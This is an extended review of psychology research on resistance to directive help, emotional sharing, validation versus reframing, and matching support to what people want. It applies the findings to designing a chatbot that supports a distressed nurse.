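Other researchers have found the same immediate reaction, though not always a strong one. *A functional analysis of resistance during parent training therapy*, a study of the treatment of 70 children, reports that therapists' efforts to intervene immediately produced resistance from the parents. Both the efforts and the resistance grew between the start and the middle of treatment. Bischoff and Tracey (1995), in *Client Resistance as Predicted by Therapist Behavior*, studied ten well-known archived therapy sessions and found that directive remarks raised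 the chance of resistance only slightly.

*Empirical studies of noncompliance to behavioral therapy* (Reynolds, 1998) found the reverse. It followed six pairs, each a therapist and a mother, through six sessions of parent training. The mothers were more likely to show noncompliance right after the therapist had been supportive than right after the therapist had been directive.

The most likely explanation is that, as Reynolds also found, these therapists tended to respond to noncompliance with support. Supportive remarks therefore often came in the middle of a disagreement, when the mother might well have objected again whatever the therapist said. Support may also make people feel safer about disagreeing. Six pairs are too few to tell which explanation is right. Patterson and Forgatch's experiment is less open to this problem because the therapists switched style on instruction, not in response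 to the parent.

Across whole sessions, Reynolds's results were closer to the usual pattern. Mothers whose therapists were more directive completed less homework, while those whose therapists were more supportive were more satisfied and less noncompliant overall.

Reynolds also ran an experiment that comes closer than any of these to what a chatbot would do. Undergraduates learned progressive muscle relaxation, which involves tensing and then releasing one group of muscles after another. Some students had a directive lesson, which described relaxation as an expert would. Others had a supportive lesson, which concentrated on fitting the exercise into the student's daily life. Both groups were about equally cooperative during the lesson, but students who had the supportive lesson said they enjoyed it more and reported doing more of the homework.

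So students can sit politely through a lesson and then not practise. A designer who watched only for complaints would have rated the two lessons equally good. The nurse might likewise sincerely thank the chatbot for the two-column exercise and never try it.

### What resistance costs

Teaching too early may do more harm than making people grumble, because several studies reviewed by Aviram link resistance to how much people engage with treatment and benefit from it. In one, resistance was rare in the first session of therapy for depressed adolescents, but it accounted for 33% of the variation in how much they engaged with later sessions. In another, on people with generalised anxiety disorder (persistent worry that is hard to control), those who resisted more did less homework, and resistance accounted for 36% of the variation in how well treatment worked. In an earlier study of 27 families,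 *Observation of client resistance*, resistance was related to whether families completed treatment, and only 18 did.

Some of these correlations may be misleading, because people with worse problems, or who never wanted to come, would probably resist more and improve less whatever the therapist did. Aviram also describes a trial that partly addresses this problem, in which problem drinkers were randomly assigned to a directive or a client-centred counsellor. Because the assignment was random, the trial shows that the directive style caused more resistance. Resistance in turn predicted worse drinking up to a year later, though that link is still a correlation.

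Help that comes too fast can also get in the way of learning, even when the person doesn't resist it. In *The Righting Reflex*, Rollnick gives the example of a mother who keeps correcting her child's moves while teaching the child to do a puzzle. The child gets help with every piece and doesn't learn to solve the puzzle alone. This applies most to advice and ready-made reappraisals, which leave the nurse nothing to work out.

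### Some people do better with direction

Beutler and colleagues combined 12 studies of psychotherapy, with 1,102 patients, to test whether patients who habitually resist do better with a less directive therapist, and patients who resist little do better with a more directive one. Patients with a good match improved more than those with a poor match. The effect, d = 0.82, is the best-known number in this area, and it measures the advantage of matching the therapy to the patient, not of gentle therapy over directive therapy. (The statistic d is the difference between two groups measured in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.8 large.) The match accounted for about 15% of the variation in outcome.

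*Compendium of treatment adaptations*, a 2013 summary, gives a slightly lower figure of 0.76 for the same analysis. A later revision, *Adapting psychotherapy to patient reactance level*, added to the evidence, with 13 studies and 1,208 patients, and reports d = 0.79. It also reports that highly reactant patients did better with a reflective, nondirective therapist, and that patients low in reactance did better with a directive one, though this second effect was weaker.

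Beutler and colleagues contrast Lisa, who asked what to do next and wanted a solution as quickly as possible, with Ray, a cocaine user whose lawyer had sent him to treatment. Ray sat in sullen silence for two sessions and either skipped his homework or did it obviously wrong. A chatbot that only reflected feelings would exasperate Lisa, but one that taught from the first message would confirm Ray's low opinion of treatment.

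The size of the effect is uncertain. It ranged from 0.14 to 1.40 in the individual studies, so something besides the match must matter a good deal. Researchers measure patients' resistance with several scales that agree poorly with one another, and in some studies they inferred how directive a therapist was from the type of therapy. The patients were also in treatment for problems such as depression, alcohol misuse and borderline personality disorder, so it is doubtful that the results apply to a tired nurse talking to an AI at one in the morning.

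Clinicians also disagree about what resistance is. Beutler and colleagues measure it mainly as a lasting trait, though they accept that it also rises and falls within a session. SAMHSA's *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2019), a US government guide, follows Miller and Rollnick in treating resistance as an expression of mixed feelings about change, "not a client trait or characteristic". If resistance is mostly a trait, a chatbot would need to have information about the user before choosing how to help. If it is mostly a reaction, the chatbot would need to detect when the conversation has gone wrong, and a user who resented a lesson on Thursday night might welcome it on Saturday.

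### How Linehan came to add acceptance

Linehan's dialectical behaviour therapy began as an attempt to treat highly suicidal people with standard behaviour therapy. According to *History of DBT*, the therapists first concentrated on teaching clients to solve problems. This required clients to make very difficult changes in their lives, and they found it extremely invalidating. Some lashed out at their therapists, and others dropped out.

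The therapists then went to the other extreme and offered mainly warmth and acceptance. Clients were just as frustrated and said the treatment wasn't doing enough to solve their problems.

The version of the treatment that lasted combined accepting clients as they were with pushing them to change. Even this didn't work at first, because clients working on one problem had to put up with the pain of all their others, and many couldn't. So Linehan added skills for tolerating distress and accepting facts they couldn't change. She had to look for these outside psychotherapy, in Zen and Western contemplative practice, because behaviour therapy at the time was almost entirely about change.

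This account of trial and error comes from the treatment's proponents and has no comparison group. The clients were also in far more danger and pain than most people who write to a chatbot about work. The account is still useful evidence because the same clinic tried both extremes and clients complained about each. If the nurse's chatbot only validated her every night, she might eventually make the second complaint.

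The therapists found it nearly impossible to deal with a client's crises and teach skills in the same 60 minutes. They kept teaching skills but split the treatment into two parts, one for current problems and motivation, and the other for skills, with handouts, rehearsal, feedback and homework. Clients in skills training therefore knew they had come for a lesson, and they could take a crisis to the other part of the treatment.

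### Is teaching itself to blame?

Someone who believes in teaching could accept nearly all of this evidence and still reject the apparent conclusion that teaching itself is harmful. There is a strong case that the harm comes from bad timing and a bossy manner instead.

In Olson's account of the trial with problem drinkers, both groups received the same feedback about their drinking, and only the delivery differed. In Reynolds's experiment, both groups of students learned the same relaxation exercise. Both results therefore concern how the material was taught. *History of DBT* also lists studies in which skills training alone, without individual therapy, helped groups such as people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and women in prison with histories of trauma.

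Aviram's own study examined therapists giving cognitive behavioural therapy, a fairly directive treatment, to people with generalised anxiety disorder. Raters scored how empathic and collaborative each therapist was when the client was disagreeing, and again in random 20-minute stretches. Clients whose therapists were more supportive during disagreements resisted less in the following session and worried less by the end of treatment. Support during the random stretches made no reliable difference.

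Olson reanalysed disagreements between therapists and clients in the same trial, including clients who also received motivational interviewing, and divided what therapists said into support and demand. Demand meant directive remarks intended to fix the client's problem. Of the measures, only demand during a disagreement predicted how much clients worried a year after treatment.

An older study in Aviram's review supports the same conclusion. Clients did worse when their therapists concentrated heavily on cognitive techniques, but the link was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the quality of the relationship. Clients did worse when therapists responded to a strained relationship by applying the technique more rigidly.

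This objection works against the view that a chatbot should comfort people and never teach them. It is weaker against the original argument, which was about lessons that come too early, and it makes that argument more precise. But it also exposes a weakness in the argument, because none of these researchers gave people the same lesson, in the same words, at two different points in a conversation. Patterson and Forgatch changed what the therapist did, Reynolds changed the style of the lesson, and the reactance experiments compared kind messages with unkind ones. It is reasonable to think that people respond better to a lesson at the fourth message than to the same lesson at the first, and this fits what Linehan's clients said, but it remains largely an inference.

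The evidence is firmer on what a helper should do after getting the timing wrong. If the chatbot offers the two columns too soon, the nurse might reply that she isn't going to start doing worksheets at one in the morning. The chatbot could then agree that it was the wrong time and ask what happened after the handover, which would probably have little downside. Explaining again why the technique works would be the one response that Olson's analysis associated with more worry a year later.

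## Whether being heard is enough for recovery

A chatbot could avoid teaching skills too soon by never teaching them. It could listen to the nurse every night, tell her that her humiliation makes sense, and stop there. That would be a sensible design if feeling heard were enough for her to recover from what happened at the handover.

Getting over an upsetting event could mean relief or recovery. Relief is feeling better now, as when the nurse puts down her phone and falls asleep. Recovery is a lasting reduction in the distress that remembering the event causes. The nurse has recovered if, three weeks later, a colleague mentions that evening and she doesn't feel sick.

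The evidence that talking about an emotional experience brings recovery is much weaker than the common belief that it helps. In a survey of 1,024 people described in *Social Sharing of Emotion, Emotional Recovery, and Interpersonal Aspects* (Zech, Rimé and Nils, 2004), 89% agreed that talking about such an experience brings relief, and almost nobody disagreed.

### Rimé's model

The Belgian psychologist Bernard Rimé studies what people do after an emotional event. In 80 to 95% of cases, they tell somebody about it. *Beyond the Myth of Venting* (Nils and Rimé, 2012) sets out his model of what this achieves. When the nurse describes the handover, she recalls it, interprets it as she did at the time, and so feels the same emotion again. Putting the emotion into words may therefore make her feel slightly worse for a while.

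According to the model, three kinds of thought keep bringing an event back to mind:

- A goal that the event blocked. The nurse wants her team to see her as careful, and now she thinks they don't.
- A belief that the event contradicted. She used to think that managers on her ward treated hard-working people fairly.
- The first interpretation of the event, if it hasn't changed. As long as the scene means that her supervisor wants her gone, remembering it will hurt in the same way.

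Recovery requires work on these thoughts. She might find another way to earn the team's respect, revise her belief about managers, or see the event differently. A listener can help with this by giving cognitive support, which means helping her see the event differently.

Comfort, empathy and validation, known as socio-affective support, ease the anxiety, insecurity and helplessness that people feel after a bad event. They also bring the person closer to whoever gives the support. But the thoughts that sustain the emotion remain, so Nils and Rimé expect the relief to wear off within hours, and the feeling and the wish to talk about it to return.

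Ordinary conversations seldom include much cognitive support. Rimé, Paez and colleagues argue in *The Social Sharing of Emotions in Interpersonal and in Collective Situations* that people who have just had an upsetting experience hold on to the goals it blocked and their first interpretation of it, and don't feel ready to change either. Listeners also say less as the story gets more intense, and hug or touch the person instead. A chatbot can't do that, so it keeps producing words when a friend would say less.

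Burleson and Goldsmith were more optimistic than Rimé that talking about feelings leads people to rethink the event. Rimé expects people to tell the story the way they already see it unless the listener does something to change that.

### Talking feels more useful than it proves to be

Zech and Rimé ran two experiments to test whether talking speeds up recovery (*Is talking about an emotional experience helpful?*, 2005). In the first, people talked to an interviewer about the feelings involved in an upsetting event, the facts of the event, or something trivial. In the second, people talked about a recent event they hadn't got over, a different emotional event, or something trivial, or didn't talk at all.

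The event's emotional impact declined in every group, but no faster among people who had talked about the event, whether the researchers asked after three days, a week or two months. Yet people who had talked about emotional experiences said they got more out of the session.

Zech's (2000) doctoral thesis, *The Effects of the Communication of Emotional Experiences*, gives detailed figures for an experiment with the first of these designs. The 51 participants rated on a ten-point scale how strongly they still felt about the most upsetting event of their lives. Over the following week, the average fell from 6.0 to 4.0 among those who had talked about their feelings, from 6.8 to 4.5 among those who had kept to the facts, and from 6.1 to 5.0 among those who had discussed something trivial. Two months later, the three groups rated the benefit of the session at 3.9, 3.6 and 2.6 on a scale from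 0 to 6.

The differences in recovery weren't statistically significant, but the drop was about twice as large in the two groups that had talked about the event. With about 17 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit, so it is only weak evidence that talking does nothing.

In the second, much larger experiment that Zech and colleagues describe, 278 psychology students each interviewed two volunteers, and impact fell by a similar amount in all four groups. People who talked about a different emotional event from the one the researchers were tracking also felt that the session had helped, more than those in the control groups did. Their sense of benefit must have come from something other than working through the tracked event, perhaps from having someone's full attention for half an hour.

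The same gap appears after disasters. In psychological debriefing, people who have been through a traumatic event meet soon afterwards to describe what happened, what they thought and what was worst. Zech and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that debriefing doesn't reduce symptoms of post-traumatic stress and may do harm. Most participants nevertheless call it useful. If a designer asked the nurse at the end of a chat whether it had helped, she would probably say yes and mean it, but the designer still wouldn't know whether the handover would trouble her less the following week.

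Experiments on writing, however, show that putting feelings into words can do some good. The American psychologist James Pennebaker and others asked people to write about past traumas for 15 to 30 minutes on several days. In many of these studies, the writers later had fewer symptoms or doctor's visits than people who wrote about trivial topics. But the studies measured general health, not how much the memory still hurt, and people who write alone for an hour or more may do a lot of rethinking. The nurse's conversation is somewhere between writing and talking, because she types her story but gets an answer within seconds.

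### An upsetting film, watched twice

People's own troubles differ so much that it's hard to isolate what a listener contributes, so several researchers have used a film to upset all their participants in the same way. Nils and Rimé summarise one such experiment by Lepore and colleagues (2004). After the film, participants either talked to a listener who validated them, talked to a listener who challenged their view of the film, talked alone, or didn't talk. Only those with the challenging listener recovered better than those who didn't talk.

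That is a comparison with silence, so it doesn't prove that challenge works better than validation. The evidence against talking on its own is also mixed. In two earlier film experiments, people who had simply talked about the film felt less stressed or more positive at a second viewing than people who had only watched it.

Nils and Rimé then ran the experiment most relevant to chatbots that both comfort and teach. Each of 89 psychology students brought someone close to them, usually a friend but sometimes a partner or sibling. The guest watched a nine-and-a-half-minute film about the worst of human nature. It showed cruelty at livestock markets, Nazi concentration camps, and two teenage girls whom adults had forced into prostitution as children.

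Meanwhile the student read instructions for a conversation of five to ten minutes. Half the students were told to be empathic, by listening and showing understanding and sympathy, and the other half to stay emotionally neutral. Within each half, about half were also told to reframe the film by presenting a positive view of it, and the rest to give no opinion. This produced four groups of 22 or 23 pairs.

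Just after the conversation, the guests rated how much the film had upset them. Two days later, 81 of them came back, watched the film again and gave a new rating. The second viewing makes this a test of recovery, because it brought the event back to mind after the comfort had had time to fade.

| What the student did | Upset after talking (1–10) | Closeness after talking (1–7) | Upset after second viewing (1–10) | Benefit reported after two days (1–7) |
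|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy and reframing | 6.50 | 6.43 | 6.09 | 4.62 |
| Empathy only | 7.55 | 6.50 | 7.15 | 4.47 |
| Reframing only | 5.82 | 6.05 | 5.30 | 4.23 |
| Neither | 6.65 | 5.86 | 7.02 | 3.70 |

After the second viewing, people who had heard a reframe rated the film's impact at 5.70, against 7.08 for those who hadn't. Researchers usually call a difference of this size, about 0.6 standard deviations, medium. People who hadn't heard a reframe were as upset the second time as the first. Reframing had also lowered the ratings just after the conversation, and on both days it left people with a better opinion of human nature.

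Empathy made guests feel closer to the student and less lonely, but also more upset just after the conversation (7.01, against 6.23 with a neutral student). All three effects had gone two days later. Guests who had received empathy still tended to rate the conversation as more beneficial, on a measure that included statements that it had reduced their negative feelings. Because it had not reduced them, Nils and Rimé suggest that people mistake the pleasure of closeness for recovery.

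For a designer, the most useful result is that the two factors didn't interact, meaning that the effect of one didn't depend on the other. Nils and Rimé found no sign that a reframe worked only when it came from a warm friend, or that it made the friend seem less warm. Guests whose student offered both empathy and a reframe felt about as close to the student as guests who got only empathy, and they were about a point less upset by the film on both days, so one short conversation could apparently provide both closeness and relief.

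With only about 20 people in each group, though, the experiment could have detected only a large interaction. And clumsier reframing does seem to reduce closeness. In an earlier experiment by Nils, which Zech and colleagues describe, students either validated a friend's reactions to a film or reappraised and minimised them. Friends who received validation felt closer to the student and less lonely. Minimising belongs near the bottom of Burleson's scale, so it may well explain the difference, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of reappraisal.

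### What counted as reframing

The instructions Nils and Rimé gave the students make the result harder to apply to the nurse. Students who reframed had to point out that such pictures had done some good: Thailand had toughened its penalties for sex tourism, the livestock markets in the film had closed, and a court at Nuremberg had judged some of the Nazis responsible. They also had to mention that people develop vaccines and fight poverty.

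Much of that is good news as well as a new interpretation. Someone who learns that the markets have closed has less to be upset about. A chatbot has no such news for the nurse. It doesn't know whether her supervisor regrets what he said, so it could only guess that "perhaps he was under pressure", which she can easily reject.

The reframing students also had to insist that the guest's emotions were "completely normal and legitimate". This is validation at roughly the fifth of Linehan's six levels, and even students who were otherwise meant to show no empathy had to offer it. Students in the empathy-only group were to show understanding but never give an opinion about the film, so they would have found it awkward to say that anyone would be horrified by it. The experiment therefore compared reframing that included validation with a limited form of validation. It is better evidence for validating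 a feeling and then reframing the event than for reframing alone.

Nils and Rimé recommend comfort soon after an event and cognitive support later, when people are readier for it. This is plausible and fits the complaints of Linehan's early clients, but it doesn't follow from their own results, because reframing worked for students who started it within minutes of the film. Perhaps it worked because the film horrified the students but didn't threaten their jobs or their pride, whereas the nurse has some stake in her version of the handover.

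The sample was also small, so the true difference two days later could plausibly be anything from about 0.4 to 2.4 points on the ten-point scale. Several other effects were marginal, including the benefit guests felt from empathy and the effect of reframing on their belief in a just world. The researchers took no rating before the conversation, so they could compare groups but couldn't measure how far anyone's distress had fallen. A guest whose friend had just argued that the film did some good might also have felt slightly foolish reporting that it was still very upsetting.

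### When sharing turns into dwelling

Friends can also keep each other upset through co-rumination, in which they repeatedly go over the same problem, guess at its causes and concentrate on how bad it feels. The psychologist Amanda Rose introduced the idea in 2002 in research on children's friendships. She and others found that, especially among girls, co-rumination was associated with both closer friendships and more depression and anxiety.

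This is roughly what we would expect from Rimé's model if two people often talked about a problem and neither offered a new view of it. Each telling would revive the feeling and bring the pair closer, and that closeness would make another telling more likely.

For instance, the nurse writes on Friday that her supervisor barely looked at her. The chatbot answers that this must have hurt after what he did, and asks what she thinks he has been telling the others, which she hadn't considered. Each of the chatbot's messages is sympathetic, and a rater scoring them one at a time might give them good marks for person-centredness. But by the end of the chat, her interpretation hasn't changed and she has a new worry.

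People keep talking about events they haven't recovered from. Zech and colleagues report eight studies in which the more an event still upset people, the more they talked about it and felt the need to. In six of the eight, distress correlated more strongly with the need to talk than with actual talking. The researchers suggest that social constraints hold people back from talking. One such constraint may be that even a patient friend eventually changes the subject. A chatbot removes most such social constraints. If the nurse writes to it about the same handover every night for three weeks, that may be a sign that she isn't recovering.

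People with bigger problems have more to talk about, and some would be just as distressed with nobody to tell, so the chatbot wasn't necessarily making her worse. Co-rumination also differs from validation, which may take a sentence or two and doesn't require asking for the story again.

### When the trouble is one's own

People in the film experiment were upset about other people's suffering. Batenburg and Das (2014) came closer to the nurse's situation in *An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events*, which had 115 people write for 15 minutes about a stressful event in their own lives. Some wrote about their deepest emotions, and others about what they had learned and how they saw the event. Each person then received either a short reply, supposedly from another participant, or no reply.

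The comforting reply included the sentence "I understand how it must have felt". The reply meant to encourage reappraisal said that the reader admired how the writer had dealt with the situation, and that the writer would know better how to handle it next time. Emotional writers who got the reappraisal reply were less distressed than those who got comfort or no reply, although Batenburg and Das had expected them to benefit most from comfort. People liked the comforting reply, but it reduced distress no more than getting no reply. Neither reply made a difference to people who had already reappraised the event in their writing.

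This supports Rimé's distinction using people's own troubles and written replies from a stranger, which resembles a chat with a language model. But the researchers measured distress only right after the reply, so they tested relief rather than recovery, and according to Rimé, comfort should provide relief. The replies were also the same for everyone, and a generic "I understand" is weak comfort. Praise for how someone has coped is pleasant to hear even if it doesn't change how they interpret their troubles, so the result may have as much to do with encouragement as with reappraisal.

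In *Effectiveness of Extrinsic Emotion Regulation Strategies in Text-Based Online Communication*, Nozaki and Mikolajczak (2023) studied 116 students in Japan who posted about distressing experiences on an anonymous forum and answered one another for three weeks. The students wrote 582 posts and 1,823 replies. Each poster rated how strong the emotion was and how much each reply eased it, and coders counted the sentences in each reply that used a given strategy.

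Empathy and reappraisal both helped on average. Each empathic sentence went with a rating 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale, and each reappraising sentence with one 0.10 points higher. When a person's emotion was milder than usual for them, each sentence of reappraisal or problem-solving added 0.18 points, but when it was stronger than usual, neither had any detectable effect. Nozaki and Mikolajczak had predicted this for reappraisal, because considering another interpretation takes mental effort that very upset people are less able to make.

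These effects are small, and again they concern relief. They suggest that a reframe probably doesn't help someone who is very upset, not that it does harm. Still, they are a reason to doubt that the film result applies to the nurse at one in the morning. An alternative view of her supervisor might be useless that night but helpful on Saturday, when the scene bothers her less.

The kind of emotion may matter as well as its strength. Shu and colleagues (2021) had people write about an event that made them anxious or sad, and others wrote back to help. In the first of two studies, advice worked better for anxiety and emotional support worked better for sadness. The explanation is that anxious people face a threat they may still be able to change, while sad people have lost something for good. The nurse's situation has some of both, since the humiliation has already happened but she has to face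 her supervisor again the next day.

The preprint *More Validation, Less Reappraisal* offers the most direct challenge to the film experiment, using data from daily life. In its two studies, 131 people in Germany and 219 in the United States answered questions on over 6,000 occasions. After an interaction, they reported which of 15 strategies they had used to influence the other person's emotions and how well it had worked. In these reports, validation and soothing were the most effective. Reappraisal and problem-solving, which often work well when people use them on themselves, gave inconsistent results.

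The ratings came from the helpers rather than the people they helped. A helper can see someone relax after a kind word, but can't see how that person feels when they remember the event days later. Rimé would expect helpers to rate comfort highly because its effects are quick and visible, so the two sets of results are compatible. However, the daily-life studies suggest that the reappraisals ordinary people offer often don't help, perhaps because few include news as good as the closure of a livestock market.

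Reappraisal does somewhat better in questionnaire research. In *What Do We Do to Help Others Feel Better?*, MacCann, Double and colleagues developed a scale of eight ways people try to improve someone else's mood. Making the person feel valued had the strongest links to outcomes such as well-being and relationship quality, followed by reframing and then receptive listening. These are correlations, so happy people in good relationships may simply do more of all three. But the findings are slight evidence against the idea that a helper has to choose between reframing and warmth.

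### From a reframe to a skill

If the film results hold up, a chatbot that only comforts the nurse gives her a real but short-lived benefit, and she may overestimate how much it has helped. That strengthens the case for also helping her with how she sees the event, but it doesn't justify replacing comfort with reframing. Feeling less alone for an evening has value in itself, even if the feeling has faded by the weekend. The reframing that worked best on paper also came from someone who told the guest that their feelings were legitimate.

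It is a much weaker argument for teaching, because in the film experiment the student supplied the reframe and the guest only had to accept it. Given similar help, the nurse might recover fully from this handover but be no better able to cope with the next one.

Some evidence suggests that people can come up with reappraisals themselves. Batenburg and Das describe an experiment by Lu and Stanton in which people wrote about a stressful experience with instructions for emotional disclosure, reappraisal or both. Combining the two improved physical symptoms and positive feelings the most. The writers produced their own reappraisals, as people in some of the comforting experiments seem to have done. But they had instructions on what to consider, so the study can't show whether they would have reappraised unprompted.

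Nils and Rimé's design could test teaching with a small change. One group of students could give their guests a reframe, as before, while another group taught their guests to look for one and had them practise on the first film. Two days later, all the guests would watch a different film, with no friend waiting outside. Guests who knew only that the livestock markets had closed could not apply that reframe to the new film.

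## How a listener can tell which help is wanted

The nurse never told the chatbot what she wanted from it. She might want sympathy, a plan for tomorrow's shift, or a second opinion on whether he really wants her gone. She might only want to type it out before bed. A listener can guess from the kind of problem she has or how she describes it, or can ask her.

### Matching help to the problem

The best-known rule for guessing which help is wanted is the optimal matching model, which the psychologists Carolyn Cutrona and Daniel Russell set out in 1990. They proposed that support works best when its kind fits the problem. *Stressors Disclosed on Reddit by Caregivers of Older Adults and Social Support* describes the model's two broad kinds of support. Action-facilitating support, such as advice or practical help, can remove the cause of the stress. Nurturant support, such as empathy, praise and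 a sense of belonging, helps people bear it. The model recommends action-facilitating support for problems that people can control and nurturant support for problems that they can't. The National Cancer Institute's *Social Support* makes the stronger claim that support improves coping only to the extent that its type matches the problem's demands.

Some cases are clear. A nurse locked out of the new rota system needs the password, and one whose father died on Sunday doesn't need tips. But the handover is both kinds of problem at once, because she can't undo what her supervisor said, though she has some control over whether she speaks to him tomorrow. So the model gives a reason to offer her both kinds of help, but not a way to tell which she would want at one in the morning.

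Tests on married couples have only partly supported the model. When 60 married people told their spouse about something stressful, they judged only one of five kinds of support, information, differently depending on how controllable the event was. They valued comfort about equally either way.

Horowitz and colleagues (2001) looked at how people describe a problem as well as the problem itself. They gave listeners an upsetting situation in which the speaker stressed either not coping ("I don't know what to do") or feelings ("I feel awful"). Listeners tended to answer the first with solutions and the second with comfort. On this view, the same handover could call for different help on different nights, depending on how the speaker describes it. But a remark like "I just stood there" could be about either coping or shame.

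### What people expect to want

*Sense or sensibility?* (Pauw and colleagues, 2017) describes two experiments that tested whether the help people want depends on the emotion they feel. In the first, 276 people in five groups imagined phoning a friend about an upsetting event. The sadness group imagined that another friend had died of leukaemia, and the anger group that someone had failed to return a borrowed car in time for a job interview. The worry group imagined that a friend might have been in a train accident, and the regret group that they had missed a chance to visit a grandmother in hospital. The fifth group imagined an ordinary bad day.

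Everyone then rated four replies from the friend: comfort alone, cognitive support alone, and the same two messages together in either order. People liked cognitive support alone least, by between 0.33 and 0.54 standard deviations. In a second experiment, with 187 people and new stories for the four specific emotions, the gaps were slightly smaller, at 0.31 to 0.38. The dislike was much stronger for some emotions than for others.

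| Emotion | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | Comfort alone rated best, cognitive support alone worst | Cognitive support alone rated worst, the rest about equal |
| Sadness | Every reply with comfort beat cognitive support alone | Comfort alone rated best |
| Worry | Comfort then cognitive support beat cognitive support alone | Comfort alone rated worst |
| Regret | Comfort then cognitive support beat comfort alone | No differences |

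Pauw and colleagues suggest that certainty explains this. An angry person is sure who is to blame, and a grieving person is sure of the loss, so neither has much need for another view. Worried and regretful people have doubts that another view might settle. The anger story in the second experiment was about being falsely accused of betraying someone's trust, which is similar to what happened to the nurse that evening. She would probably react badly to "perhaps he was under pressure himself". But she is also worried about losing her job, and she might welcome a second opinion about that.

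The messages themselves may explain some of the dislike. The cognitive reply to the death from leukaemia began "Fortunately, she will no longer be in pain". In the second experiment, the reply to a friend's suicide was "At least you know that this is what she wanted". Many people would find that appalling even if they had no objection to reappraisal. The participants were also only imagining their troubles, so the ratings measure what people expect to appreciate.

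The first experiment also found a small preference, of 0.23 standard deviations, for hearing comfort before cognitive support, but it came entirely from the group who imagined an ordinary bad day. The second experiment left that story out and found no preference for either order. These experiments come closest to the missing test of timing, in which people would get the same help in the same words earlier or later, but here both messages arrived within one imagined reply. The results suggest that including comfort matters more than putting it first. Putting comfort first is still sensible for a chatbot, since neither experiment found that it did any harm.

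In the first study of *Social Emotion Regulation Strategies Are Differentially Helpful for Anxiety and Sadness*, Shu, Bolger and Ochsner had 100 people each write about two current events in their own lives, one that made them anxious and one that made them sad. The study paired advice with anxiety and emotional support with sadness, but it measured only what people expected to help. For the sad event, people expected emotional support to help more than advice (7.1 against 6.4 on a nine-point scale). For the anxious event, they rated both at about 7.

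Another 88 people read some of these accounts as potential helpers, and they saw a much sharper contrast than the people in trouble did. They rated advice more than a point higher than emotional support for anxiety, and emotional support more than a point higher than advice for sadness.

In the second study, 131 people with money worries or a lost relationship received a real written reply from a helper trained either to suggest changes to the situation or to offer a reappraisal. Anxious people rated the practical suggestions higher (5.1 against 4.4 out of 7), and sad people rated the reappraisals higher (5.3 against 4.7). The pattern was similar a month later and didn't depend on how controllable people thought their event was. This suggests a listener should consider the emotion as well as the problem. However, the pattern was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted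 for traits such as anxiety and empathy, and none of the individual comparisons was significant.

Sad participants liked reappraisal in Shu and colleagues' study but disliked it in *Sense or sensibility?*, probably because the two studies compared it with different things. Shu and colleagues compared it with practical suggestions, and recipients felt that the reappraising replies contained more emotional support. A sad person may well prefer a kind new perspective to practical suggestions, and prefer plain sympathy to both.

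In all of these studies, including the one with married couples, distressed people valued comfort about as much in one situation as in another. The situation did affect whether they wanted something else as well. A chatbot that isn't sure what the nurse wants can therefore start by validating her, and then only has to guess whether to add anything.

### Picking up the signs

People give clues about what they want. In the first experiment in *I hear you (not)* (2018), also by Pauw and colleagues, 187 people recorded themselves talking about a time they had feared losing someone, as if on a video call with a friend. Some were told to talk in a way that would get them comfort, and others a different perspective. The comfort group used more words for feelings. The perspective group made more judgements about the event, such as how unfair it was, and asked more often for the friend's opinion.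 These differences were modest, and people in every group wanted comfort about equally.

Listeners largely missed such clues. The researchers had 200 people read stories about a cheating boyfriend and a sudden job loss. One version of each story contained eight words for feelings, another contained eight judgements, and a third had neither. Whichever version they read, people thought the speaker wanted comfort far more than a new perspective.

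Another 224 people read milder stories, including a version in which the speaker directly asked three times about the listener's own experience, feelings and thoughts. Even these readers mostly thought the speaker wanted comfort, and the requests didn't make them significantly more likely to think the speaker wanted cognitive support. The more upset the speaker seemed, the more they thought the speaker wanted comfort.

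It is reasonable to assume that a speaker wants comfort, because most people do. But someone who sincerely asks "what do you think?" may just get more sympathy. Listeners in Horowitz and colleagues' experiment were more responsive to wording, perhaps because it measured their replies, not their beliefs about what the speaker wanted.

Listeners seem to do better in live conversation. In *The Dynamics of Interpersonal Emotion Regulation*, Pauw and colleagues (2025) recorded conversations in which one person told another about an upsetting situation for eight minutes. The participants were 104 pairs of same-sex strangers, according to Simply Psychology's summary of the study. Afterwards, both people watched the recording in 20-second segments. The sharer rated what support they had wanted at each point, and the listener rated what they had given. When sharers wanted more of one kind of support,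 listeners tended to give more of it.

Sharers wanted more comfort and more cognitive support as their emotion grew stronger, although the researchers had expected them to want less cognitive support. Listeners who judged the strength of the emotion accurately came closer to giving the comfort that sharers wanted, but were no better at matching the wish for cognitive support. According to Simply Psychology, they offered less cognitive support when emotion was intense, which was when sharers wanted it most. Sharers may not have lost much, given that Nozaki and Mikolajczak's forum users got no detectable benefit from reappraisal when they were unusually upset.

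The study can't show that the wishes caused the support. Sharers rated their wishes while watching what they had received, and it's easy to remember wanting something that turned out well. Still, live conversation could improve matching, because a friend who gets the wrong kind of help can correct the listener by frowning or saying "no, that's not it".

Chi and colleagues note that psychologists distinguish venting, which is open-ended and seeks acknowledgement, from advice-seeking, which looks for solutions and concerns the future. A chatbot can't see a person's face, but it can use their next message to judge which kind of help they want. If it suggests that a nurse speak to her supervisor, and she replies "yeah, maybe" and goes back to how nobody met her eye, she has shown that she wants acknowledgement. If she instead asks "how do I even walk in there tomorrow?", that question is a better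 sign that she wants advice than any count of emotional words.

### Asking outright

Listeners miss so many clues that it makes sense to ask people what they want. The New York Times columnist Jancee Dunn recommends asking people who are upset, "Do you want to be helped, heard or hugged?" Indisputably's *Do You Want to Be Helped, Heard or Hugged?* endorses the question because it can give people a sense of control, and adds that some want help only after they feel heard.

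In an article in the newsletter Sisters from AARP, a writer describes trying the question on another woman, who was quiet for what felt like a full minute, said she guessed she wanted to be heard, and then found her own solution by talking. Jamila Jones, a counsellor quoted in the article, says that asking the question respects people's autonomy and can help those who don't yet know what would make them feel better.

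These are anecdotes, and there is little direct evidence on what happens when a friend or a chatbot asks the question. The closest experiments are about permission to give advice. *Advise with Permission?* compares advisers who offered advice and waited for a yes, gave it without asking, or offered it, heard a no and gave it anyway. In the first of two studies, people thought worst of the advice they had declined and were least inclined to follow it. Waiting for a yes did better than not asking only on people's intention to use the advice, and only when the task was highly personal. Permission made a clearer difference in the second study, whose participants weren't students.

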